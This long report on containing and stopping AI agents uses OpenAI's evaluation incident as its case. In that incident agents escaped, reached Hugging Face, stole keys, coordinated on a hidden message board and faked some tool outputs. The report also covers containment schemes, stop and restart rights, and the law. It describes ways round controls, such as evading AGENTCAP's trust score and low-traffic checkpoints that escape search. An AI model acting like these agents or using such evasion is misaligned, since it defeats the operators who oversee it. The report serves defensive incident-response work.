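Responders found six pods, 311 repositories and 22 accounts, but these counts cannot show that nothing else remained. For example, staff reported the model family's workloads shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family on 29 July, nearly ten days after the first stops. OpenAI describes it as low-traffic, so leaving it running may have done little harm. However, responders who search for unusual activity are more likely to miss a program with so little traffic.

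A complete inventory would list every running copy of a model, where its weights are stored, which keys it can use and what it has created. Staff could compare that list with what the computers are running. OpenAI is now developing company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, which suggests that its responders had no single command for this in July.

Anyone with access to a copy of the weights can restart the model. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

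Anthropic had a similar problem finding past incidents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes three cases, disclosed in July, in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Its review covered 141,006 sessions but omitted some others, in which the company later found a fourth incident, from January, that it disclosed in September.

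The pause stopped further tests of that kind whether or not Anthropic knew about every earlier incident, but warning the affected organisations required a complete list of those incidents. A broad stop can therefore temporarily make up for a poor inventory, though staff still need the inventory to finish the response.

### How far the accounts support one another

| Account | What it covers | Main limit for judging the response |
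|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own alerts, decisions and measures up to 29 July | The company is describing its own performance |
| Hugging Face | Its own detection, revocation and rebuilding, with about 17,600 recovered agent actions | It had no direct view of OpenAI's response |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July | The agreed scope left out OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies |

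There is strong evidence that Hugging Face replaced its credentials before OpenAI asked. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, four days before either company knew of the connection, so it had no reason to fit its account to OpenAI's.

The accounts of early July are harder to reconcile. According to Willison's summary in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI said in its August talk at the Black Hat security conference that it deleted the agents' messages after the outage. OpenAI later reported that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board. Both statements could be true if staff removed the messages during the rebuild without telling those leaders what the messages were. In that case, poor communication within OpenAI would be partly to blame for the recurrence on 8 July.

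In a press article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Forlini also notes that Hugging Face's technical account includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely text. Outsiders can therefore check less of OpenAI's account.

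The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't fill that gap, because the investigators were never asked to confirm the containment chronology. The three of them worked at OpenAI for six days and did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argue that the word "independent" is misleading, because OpenAI could make redactions and the investigators will need its cooperation in future. That objection has little bearing on the chronology. The outside advisers hired to validate key findings, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI.

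Responders also need logs that the agents can't alter, so they can check the agents' own records. The investigators found false tool outputs, which all appeared to be small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To assess containment, these investigators would also need the responders' logs showing when each command took effect and what was still running afterwards.

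Agents got out again within a day of restarting, and a stolen key remained useful after the agents that took it had finished, so the incident shows that both failures are possible. OpenAI's report is most believable on points like these, and on the decision of 27 June, because they reflect badly on the company. The company's predictions about its new safeguards need independent tests.

One incident can't show how often such failures happen or which response works best. OpenAI stopped runs, removed accounts and cut network access within about a day and a half of the alert, so nobody can separate the effects of these three responses.

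## How should a response be chosen for a particular deployment?

OpenAI's responders had to choose their measures during an incident. An operator can make much of this choice beforehand, because many of the relevant facts, such as which programs share a key or what a sudden stop would damage, depend on the deployment and seldom change between incidents. When an alarm comes, the operator mainly has to judge whether it is real and how fast the harm is growing.

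### Factors to weigh

The current NIST guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), suggests judging the risk from an incident by factors such as how critical the affected asset is, how badly the incident affects operations and data, how far the activity has advanced, who the attacker seems to be, and how easily the organisation could recover. For containment, it adds how long the measure will last, since staff may tolerate a very disruptive workaround for a few hours but not for two weeks.

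Apart from duration, these factors describe the incident. They show how urgently the operator should act but give little help in deciding between revoking a key and cutting a cable. NIST's withdrawn 2012 edition, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, listed the six criteria described earlier, which apply to the containment strategy itself. *Containment*, a page in AWS's security guide for cloud customers, still gives the older list. An operator choosing a response needs both lists.

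Both editions also weigh the value of watching an attacker against the danger of delay. The only method of watching that the 2012 guide accepted was redirecting the attacker to a sandbox (a closed environment) after consulting the legal department. An organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable if the attacker uses it against somebody else. Staff could give an AI agent simulated tools to see what it does next without real effects, although an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

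### A rule for comparing responses

Neither list gives its factors any weights. One simple way to combine most of them is to estimate the average cost of each response and choose the lowest:

expected cost = *p*(*ht* + *R*) + *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *h* is the harm per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes before the response takes effect. *R* is the harm still possible afterwards through residual authority, and *C* is the collateral loss, which can include the value of any evidence the response destroys. The harm counts only if the alarm is true, but the operator bears the collateral loss either way.

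Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds seems to be sending £10,000 a minute to thieves. The figures here are invented. Revoking its key takes five minutes to take effect across every service. Killing its process takes six seconds but doesn't stop queued payments or disable copied keys. Isolating its network takes a minute and cuts off many other users.

| Response | *ht* | *R* | *C* | Expected cost at *p* = 0.2 | Expected cost at *p* = 0.6 |
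|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key revocation | £50,000 | £2,000 | £500 | £10,900 | £31,700 |
| Process termination | £1,000 | £60,000 | £300 | £12,500 | £36,900 |
| Network isolation | £10,000 | £1,000 | £20,000 | £22,200 | £26,600 |

At *p* = 0.2, revocation is cheapest because it disrupts little. At *p* = 0.6, isolation is cheapest despite its large collateral loss, because it takes effect four minutes sooner. The two cost the same when 52,000*p* + 500 = 11,000*p* + 20,000, which gives a *p* of about 0.48. The operator therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below about a half.

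Termination is the fastest of the three but is cheapest only when *p* is below about 0.02, because so much harm can follow it. If the agent worked faster, at £100,000 a minute, and the other figures stayed the same, termination would be cheapest at every probability, because each minute of delay would cost more than the queued payments and copied keys together.

### Acting at once or checking first

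The table compares responses that the operator starts immediately, but the operator could also check the alarm first. Suppose a colleague can find out for certain within one minute whether the alarm is true. If it is true, the agent does £10,000 of harm during the check, and isolating it then costs £31,000. If it is false, the operator loses almost nothing. The expected cost is 41,000*p*, or £8,200 at *p* = 0.2, which is less than the £10,900 for revoking at once. If the check took five minutes, the expected cost would be £16,200, so the operator should revoke first.

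The operator can often revoke the key while checking the alarm, then issue a new key if the alarm was false. This is a good reason to begin with a response that causes little disruption and can be reversed when the evidence is weak.

Researchers have studied this timing problem with optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to act on information that arrives gradually. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a defender who updates the probability of an intrusion after each batch of security alerts and login attempts. It proves that an optimal policy is to act as soon as this probability passes a fixed threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the approach to a series of defensive actions, again using thresholds to determine when to take them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) separates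 choosing an action from choosing when to take it, which makes the problem easier to solve.

These results support fixing thresholds in advance. However, they apply to mathematical models, and a defender needs to know how often each kind of alert appears with and without an intrusion to use them. Few operators of AI agents have records of this yet.

### Where the rule fails

Because *R* is an average, two responses with the same *R* can carry very different risks. With an *R* of £2,000, one response might leave about £2,000 of harm every time, while another might leave none in 4,999 cases out of 5,000 and £10 million in the other, which could bankrupt the company. The formula also requires operators to put a monetary value on a death. They should therefore first exclude any response that leaves a real chance of catastrophe, then use the formula to choose among the rest. If every response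 leaves such a chance, they should choose the one that makes it smallest.

Harm also seldom grows at a constant rate. An agent can leak a password in a second and do nothing worse for an hour, while an overheating reaction accelerates. In such cases, the operator should replace *ht* with an estimate of the total harm before the response takes effect.

The probability *p* that an alarm is true is easy to overestimate because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 misbehaves, and a detector catches 99% of misbehaving sessions but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. Then 100,000 sessions produce about 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so *p* is only about 0.09. An operator with no records can still calculate the value of *p* at which the preferred response changes, and consider whether the true value could plausibly lie on the other side.

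Responses also interact. If the operator of the refund agent kills the process and revokes the key together, the agent stops paying after six seconds and the copied keys stop working after five minutes, so the remaining harm might fall from £60,000 to £7,000. With collateral losses of £800, the expected cost is £2,400 at *p* = 0.2 and £5,600 at *p* = 0.6, far less than for any single response. Other combinations work less well than the same responses used alone. For example, if the operator isolates the network first, a revocation may never reach the services inside. Each realistic combination therefore needs its own row in the table, with its own values of *t*, *R* and *C*.

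### Published schemes that escalate in steps

Several research groups have designed schemes that restrict an agent gradually. One is MI9, the Barclays framework. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which supervises agents on shared research computers. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that issues a short-lived permission for each tool call and keeps a trust score for each agent.

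| Scheme | Milder steps | Stronger steps | What triggers a stronger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Closer monitoring; a ban on new plans | Loss of some tools; a closed environment with simulated tools; termination as a last resort | The kind of violation, the agent's risk tier and the business context |
| AEGIS | Less processing power; loss of access to shared files | Suspension; termination with revocation of credentials | The severity of the violation |
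| AGENTCAP | Loss of sensitive permissions | Loss of all permissions, and a sandbox | A falling trust score |

**MI9.** Wang and colleagues suggest scoring the context on five points, including the money at risk, the difficulty of recovery and the time pressure. These overlap with NIST's factors. In their investment bank example, a trading agent is monitored more closely when it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It loses access to tools if it trades something unauthorised, and is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. An agent with more autonomy gets a stronger response to the same violation.

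In tests, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts. The better of two existing monitoring systems blocked about 12%. The blocking rate matters more for containment than the detection rate, because an operator has to deal with the consequences of every attempt that succeeds.

Both figures are weak evidence because the test was closer to a simulation of MI9 than a trial of it. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs of the framework's responses and scored the results. About 65% of the scenarios contained an attack, far more than an ordinary agent would face, so the very low false-alarm rate is little help in estimating *p* in a real deployment.

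AEGIS records an agent's file access, network connections and program launches through the Linux kernel, and compares them every second with a profile of what the agent's task allows. On a real server, it detected each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The researchers launched each attack halfway through a reporting interval, so the delay depends on the interval's length. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds.

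At the one-second setting, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes is enough for a password. Revoking that password would then help, but slowing the agent down would not. The published times cover only detection, so the full time until a response takes effect is longer.

AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 7% of harmless actions caused false alarms, a run of 42 would have none about one time in 20. Li and colleagues note that AEGIS can't detect harm that the profile allows, so a person should review the profile in any high-stakes deployment.

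In AGENTCAP, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each anomaly, such as a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses the authority to change data after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third. Across 23 combinations of settings, the number of anomalies that led to sandboxing ranged from one to ten, so the scheme's severity depends greatly on how the operator tunes it.

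On AgentDojo, a public test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, AGENTCAP cut the success rate of attacks from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. These results mainly support the permission gate, because they don't isolate the effect of the trust score.

A patient attacker could also exploit the score. After one anomaly, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to raise its score from 0.56 back to 0.8. An agent that misbehaved once in every 80 actions could therefore continue indefinitely without reaching the second threshold or losing its general authority to change data. The sample policy for a bank would, however, block its payments until the score recovered. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

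### The case for and against small steps

Starting with a mild response and escalating in steps limits unnecessary losses. If nine alarms in ten are false, isolating the refund agent's network every time costs an average of £21,100 per alarm, while revoking its key costs £5,700. A mild step can also provide better evidence. An agent with an ordinary bug will probably fail with an error when it loses a permission, so if the agent immediately looks for another route, the operator has a reason to raise *p*.

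*ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports a similar argument from Bhakti Pitre, an executive at ServiceNow, a software company that sells and uses agents. Pitre says an agent that merely stops producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. But if an attacker tricks an agent with authority to give 10% discounts into giving 100%, the operator should "pull the plug". These distinctions are sensible, although ServiceNow sells tools for making them.

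Other proposals try to reduce the harm from a false alarm. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, lets people lift some restrictions by passing a challenge, while other restrictions stay until the security team has investigated. Under *Law at the Speed of AI*, the parties agree on notice periods before any trigger occurs, so that an agent's user can prepare for a narrower service.

The objection to small steps is that they give a fast or adaptive system time to act. Suppose that revocation fails to stop the refund agent in one true alarm out of five, and the operator discovers this only after five minutes and then isolates the network. Starting with revocation now costs an average of £58,300 per true alarm, compared with £31,000 for isolating at once, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.42, rather than 0.48. This calculation still assumes that the agent does nothing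 new during those five minutes, but an agent that notices it has lost one key may use the time to copy another.

Deterrence is also unreliable. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents edit, escalates from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. It notes that some agents keep no memory between sessions and so can't learn from a warning. For these agents, a rate limit helps only by slowing the harm.

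*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes isolating particular systems even at the lowest level of its escalation ladder for adversarial incidents, which seems right. Small steps are appropriate when the harm would be slow and reversible and the evidence is weak. An operator should start with a stronger response if the system could do serious harm before anyone reviews the first step, or if it has already tried to evade a control.

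Every step also needs a deadline. For example, if the harm hasn't stopped after 60 seconds, the next step should follow without further discussion. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, while still letting staff choose measures manually. Automation makes most sense for responses that are fast, easy to reverse and not very disruptive. A person should normally decide whether to use a disruptive response, unless people would be too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

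### Order and evidence

The order of a combined response depends on what each part needs in order to work. For a software agent that is not endangering anyone, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Freeze the agent, and switch off automatic restarts and any health check that would kill it.
2. Copy its memory, while a second person revokes its keys.
3. Send test requests to confirm that the services refuse those keys.
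4. Cancel queued jobs and block new runs.
5. Isolate the network if harmful activity continues.
6. Terminate the process.

If data is leaving the company, the first step should be to block the agent's outbound traffic while keeping a management channel open for the later steps. If a machine is about to injure somebody, stopping it comes before everything else, even if that destroys evidence.

Freezing the agent makes evidence easy to collect. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at one gigabyte a second takes about a minute, and the agent does nothing in that time. NIST recommended in 2012 that responders take a snapshot as soon as they suspect an incident, because staff who start investigating may accidentally alter the machine. Not every incident requires collecting evidence to courtroom standards, but Nelson and colleagues advise protecting the integrity of the records and weighing the chance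 of a prosecution against the cost of storage.

An agent that keeps long-term memories or writes its own tools needs a more detailed record, because the cause of its behaviour may remain after the process ends. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends recording which stored item triggered the behaviour, any items derived from it, the warning signal, the tool at risk, the response, and whether the item can become active again. Without this record, staff may terminate an agent and then restart it with the same faulty memory.

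The cause can also pass to other agents as data. If a hijacked agent writes a false instruction into a shared document, other agents may follow it using their own valid keys, and revoking the first agent's key won't stop them. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that contains the outside effects of such tainted data but doesn't clean the agents' memories. Its prototype becomes overloaded beyond about ten agents on three machines.

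### Plans for four deployments

The plans below apply this method to typical versions of four systems. A real plan would depend on the site's own figures and on tests of each step.

| Deployment | First response | Escalation | Final barrier | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud coding agent | Freeze it and revoke the keys issued only to it | Disable its identity, stop the deployment system and deny outbound traffic | A separate gate that admits only code a person has approved | Deleting its container first |
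| Warehouse robot | Brake nearby robots under power, then revoke the planner's authority to extend routes | Stop every robot the planner directs | Person detection and a speed limiter on the vehicle | Cutting the wireless link first |
| Driverless fleet | Withdraw the fleet from the affected type of road | Accept no new passengers and bring the cars in gradually | A separate computer in each car that can brake it | Cutting power or communications to every car at once |
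| Chemical plant optimiser | Refuse its commands and restore approved settings | Run the plant by hand, then stop the feed and keep the cooling on | An independent safety controller and relief valves | Cutting power to every actuator |

**The cloud coding agent** writes software for a company and can deploy it to customers. Suppose it starts reading stored passwords that its task doesn't require. Freezing it by mistake delays work by a few minutes, so the company can automate that step and accept many false alarms. Deleting its container destroys evidence and doesn't stop a deployment already in the queue. The gate in front of the live service blocks that deployment, as long as the agent can't use the account that approves code.

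If the passwords belong to services that other programs use, revoking them all at once could take the company's product offline. The company should replace them in order of the harm a thief could do with each, starting with any that can be used to create new accounts.

For **the warehouse robot**, by contrast, a needless stop might lose £20 of work, while a serious injury would cost far more than £200,000 on any estimate. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if only one alarm in 10,000 is true, so nobody should wait to check. Braking under power suits a moving robot better than removing the torque because it stops the robot in a shorter distance, but the robot's own protection must still work if the drive fails.

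The planner may also send other robots down the same aisle. Revoking the planner's authority to extend routes stops every robot in the fleet by the end of the stretch of route already released to it. The wireless link should stay up until every robot has confirmed that it has stopped.

In a recent example involving **the driverless fleet**, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the taxis from freeways on 11 November because the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including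 outside California, but continued rides on city streets. The suspension affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

This was closest to a narrow revocation, because the fleet lost permission to use one type of road. It stopped the high-speed driving in which the fault had appeared, with far less loss of other service than stopping every taxi. Extending the pause to other states was sensible, because cars with similar software probably share the fault. Waymo also continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel who could take over, so it could keep observing the cars.

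The pause also shows the weaknesses of a partial response. City streets have construction zones too, so the remaining service may still contain the fault, though usually at lower speeds. The ban came six days after the first November incident. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the incursions had recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. The earlier measures had evidently not removed the cause. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't show how much harm the pause prevented.

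Pausing operations by road type is too slow to stop a single car that is already misbehaving. That car needs its own minimal risk manoeuvre, or an independent brake if its main computer is at fault. Stopping a whole fleet at once could block junctions across a city and delay ambulances. Withdrawing the cars gradually takes longer but keeps the roads open.

**The chemical plant optimiser** adjusts the targets for temperature, pressure and flow every few minutes to save energy or raise output. Local controllers move the valves to meet those targets, so operators can block the optimiser's commands and keep the plant running. The main collateral loss is slightly lower output. Operators can also keep reading the optimiser's calculations, which may help them find the fault.

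Blocking new commands isn't enough if the last one was dangerous, because the local controllers will keep executing it. The first response therefore has to restore targets that engineers approved in advance. Those targets must suit the current stage of the process, since the right temperature for starting a batch may be wrong for finishing it.

The deadline for escalation should be based on the chemistry. If engineers calculate a safety margin of 11 minutes, as in the earlier cooling example, the plant might allow two minutes for the restored targets to take effect and have the safety controller stop the feed after four minutes. The relief valves would open at their set pressure even if the optimiser, the operators and the safety controller all failed.

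## Who may order a stop, and who may allow a restart?

The plans for the four deployments list measures but not who may use them. If only a senior manager can freeze the coding agent, the first step may be delayed because that manager is asleep. If anyone can unfreeze it, a colleague with a deadline may do so before investigators have finished. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what triggers a stop, who can order each kind, and what has to happen before the system runs again.

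### What happens when nobody is sure

With an automatic trigger, software stops the system as soon as an alert passes a threshold. With a human trigger, the system keeps running until a person orders a stop. With a default-to-stop trigger, the system stops unless a person decides within a set time that it may continue. This trigger works like a watchdog timer, but it requires a human decision instead of a heartbeat signal.

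OpenAI's rules of August 2026 let staff stop an experiment and make stopping the default when an alert isn't resolved quickly. A monitoring system examines models' reasoning and tool use, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a system that would terminate an evaluation if the paged staff don't respond within a short period.

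If both 30-minute periods ran to their limit, the activity would continue for an hour. That is much less than on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops, but it is still a long time for a fast agent. At that day's average rate, the agents would have read about 170 stored secrets in an hour.

The invented figures below show how the choice of rule affects missed dangers and needless stops. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts in a month, of which 10 are real. Staff leave one real alert and nine false ones unanswered. Of the nine real alerts they answer, they recognise six, wrongly dismiss one and remain unsure about two. Of the 81 false alerts they answer, they correctly dismiss 63 and remain unsure about 18.

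| Rule | Real dangers left running | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only when a person is convinced that the danger is real | 4 | 0 |
| Also stop when staff are still unsure after 30 minutes | 2 | 18 |
| Also stop when nobody answers | 1 | 27 |
| Stop automatically at every alert | 0 | 90 |

Stopping when staff are unsure, as OpenAI now expects, causes nine needless stops for each extra danger it catches. Stopping when nobody answers, as OpenAI plans, has the same ratio here. Full automation catches one more danger but causes 63 more needless stops. By the expected-cost rule, that is worthwhile only if missing a danger is worse than 63 needless stops, or if the harm would be done before staff could respond. None of these rules helps with a danger that raises no alert.

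OpenAI's pause rule also depends on what staff count as a false alert. The alert of 27 June was correct, but on-call staff let the run continue. Under the new rule, staff could again decide that an alert is accurate but the activity is acceptable. So OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. The list leaves less to the judgement of on-call staff.

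Hardware can also be designed to stop by default. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Such a chip would stop without anyone having to reach it, but a failure at the licence issuer could stop every chip that depends on that issuer.

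In every version, the default has to lead to a safe state. If nobody answers a page, the system can end a software test, but it shouldn't cut the power to a car on a motorway.

### Why a machine is easier to stop than to restart

In machine safety, many people may stop a machine but few may restart it. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action can trigger one. According to a summary from iTeh, a standards distributor, the stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. In practice, anyone within reach of the button can press it without logging in or asking permission. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, advises companies to run emergency stop cables along the entire length of some conveyor belts so that workers can reach them easily.

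The button then keeps the machine stopped. The foreword to an earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2006) lists manual resetting and a mechanical latch among the new requirements. Under the 2015 edition, the stop lasts until somebody deliberately resets it, for example by twisting the button free. The reset must only allow a restart, and somebody has to give a separate command to start the machine.

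IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, quotes a clause requiring a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machine for the reason for the stop before they release the emergency stop button. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that people may reset the stop only at the device where somebody triggered it, even if a central control room runs the whole plant. This puts the person resetting it where they can see whether a colleague is still inside the machine.

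Maintenance locks go further. Before technicians work inside a machine, they disconnect its energy supply and fasten the switch with a padlock. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency, sets out what must happen before the power returns:

- Staff inspect the work area, remove tools and spare parts, and check that the machine is intact.
- They check that everyone is in a safe position or has left the area.
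- The employee who fitted each lock removes it.
- Staff tell the affected workers that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine.

If three technicians have each fitted a lock, the machine can't run until all three have removed theirs. A supervisor who believes the work is finished can't overrule a technician who is still inside the machine.

If a technician has gone home, the employer may make an exception and remove the lock under a documented procedure, according to correspondence about the rule reproduced by J. J. Keller. The employer must verify that the technician is off the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal when they return to work.

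Some pauses don't require a lock. The US lockout rule, as reproduced in a document from Iowa State University (2019), covers servicing during normal production only if a worker has to remove or bypass a safety device or reach into a dangerous area.

These rules make sense because a mistaken restart can do far more harm than a mistaken stop. Restarting a press too early may crush a colleague, while stopping it unnecessarily only loses some production. A stop is also usually urgent, but a restart can almost always wait for an inspection.

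### Separate rights for a software agent

Software often works the other way round. Kubernetes restarts a stopped container by default, and the same administrator account can usually stop an agent, change its settings and start it again. An operator who wants the protection of the machine rules has to create separate rights. One reasonable arrangement is:

| Right | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
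| Pause one agent | Anyone who works with it, and the monitoring system | None beforehand; the system records who did it and why |
| Stop many agents, revoke a shared key or isolate a network | The incident leader on call | A second person reviews the decision afterwards |
| Place a hold that blocks a restart | Each investigator | The investigator removes it, or a manager does so under a written procedure |
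| Clear the agent for restart | Someone with no stake in its output | Staff know why it stopped and have checked for residual authority |
| Restart it | The team that runs the agent | Clearance, and no remaining holds |

The agent must not have any of the rights needed for a restart, either directly or through a person's account. It can be allowed to pause itself, because that carries little risk if staff can see that it has stopped.

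Individual holds matter most when several teams work on one incident. A network team may finish repairing a server while a colleague is still copying an agent's memory. An individual hold keeps that agent frozen until the colleague has finished, whereas a shared "resolved" button would let the network team restart everything and destroy the evidence.

The clearance condition would have been useful in July, when OpenAI resumed its evaluations before its incident leaders knew about the agents' message board in the package store. A rule like the clause IDEC quotes would at least have required somebody to explain why the agents had broken into the store. Staff might still have given an incomplete explanation and restarted too soon. OpenAI now intends to assign clear responsibility for decisions to terminate activity, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve restoration.

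Strict restart rules can discourage staff from ordering stops. If a needless stop takes two minutes to order and two days to clear, staff will hesitate, and a broad right to stop the system will be of little use. An operator can require a short clearance when a single agent was paused for an obvious reason, and a full inspection when an agent has tried to evade a control.

### Using the stop as a weapon

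A physical emergency stop is hard to abuse because the culprit has to stand beside the machine, usually in front of witnesses, and the button stops only that machine or line. A stop command sent over a network has neither limit, so one stolen account could halt every agent in a company, which is a denial of service. An attacker could also plant false evidence of misbehaviour to set off an automatic stop, or block the paging system so that nobody responds and a default-to-stop trigger fires.

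The best protection is to limit how much each person can stop. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. A company could let every employee halt a single request, but let only a few people with strong authentication halt the whole account. The vendor says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but this is its own description and not a test result.

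For a wide stop, letting one person act immediately and having a second review the order within minutes is usually better than requiring two people to approve it beforehand. Requiring two approvals would prevent one stolen account from causing the stop, but if the second person takes ten minutes to answer, an agent making 10 calls a second makes 6,000 more. If the later review finds abuse, the company can restore service quickly and remove the culprit's access. Finance usually requires two people to approve a payment beforehand because the money may be impossible to recover, whereas most software stops are easy to undo.

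That reasoning fails for systems that people depend on from minute to minute. A false stop at a hospital or power company may do permanent harm before anyone reviews it, so the wide stop there should switch control to a backup instead of just turning the system off.

### What a drill has to demonstrate

An acknowledgement proves only that some program received the stop command, as in the revocation experiment by Liu and colleagues. A drill therefore has to measure what happens where the command is meant to take effect.

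An operator can measure the time to effect with a harmless test agent that writes a numbered line to each connected service every second. Suppose a staff member orders a stop at 12:00:00 and the control panel reports success at 12:00:02. If the last line in one database is from 12:04:10, the time to effect was 4 minutes and 10 seconds, not 2 seconds. The test agent should also start a child process, queue a job for later and pass a task to a sub-agent, because these are the most likely to survive a stop.

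The drill should then run past the longest restart delay and token lifetime, to show that nothing comes back. Staff should also practise restarting the system, and refusing a restart while a hold is in place. Some drills should be held at weekends, with whoever is on call. If the system controls machinery, staff must confirm that the machinery stopped in a safe state and that the backup took over.

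There is no established interval for testing the stop function of an AI agent. Machine safety offers some comparisons:

| Safety measure | Usual interval |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | The manufacturer's guidance, according to J. J. Keller |
| Guard switches that workers seldom use, under the 2013 edition of ISO 14119 | At least monthly for the highest performance level, and yearly for the level below |
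| A company's lockout procedure, under US rules | An inspection at least once a year |

If a stop function breaks at a random time, yearly tests leave the fault unnoticed for six months on average, and monthly tests for about two weeks. Software needs more frequent tests than a button because people change it more often. A new tool, key or service can open a route that the last drill didn't cover, so the operator should repeat the automated part of the drill after every such change. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

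Even frequent drills give limited evidence about reliability. A stop function that failed 22% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all twelve monthly drills in a year. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, such as a forgotten sub-agent, than for estimating a failure rate.

### What the law requires

Three legal texts deal directly with stopping autonomous systems. In early December 2026, none of their requirements for stopping AI systems yet applied in full.

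| Text | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state | In force; applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machines have emergency stops, with limited exceptions, and releasing the stop doesn't restart them | In force; general start date 20 January 2027 |
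| US AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Large AI developers can stop their systems, and the government can order them to | A bill in committee |

**The EU AI Act.** Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the amendments postponing the high-risk rules were in force, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. According to Cooley, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendments changed the timetable but not the human oversight duties for stand-alone systems.

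Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button would probably not meet that requirement. Neither article sets conditions for a restart.

**The EU Machinery Regulation** covers restarts more directly. Under a rule kept from the older EU machinery law, which NIST summarised in a guide, a stop order lasts until somebody specifically overrides it, and releasing the stop device must not restart the machinery. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt the equipment before and after them in the line if leaving it running would be dangerous. For the warehouse robot, that could include a conveyor that keeps delivering pallets to a blocked aisle. The regulation also lets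 a remote supervisor stop or start an autonomous mobile machine or move it to a safe position, but not use the supervisory function to drive it for ordinary work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

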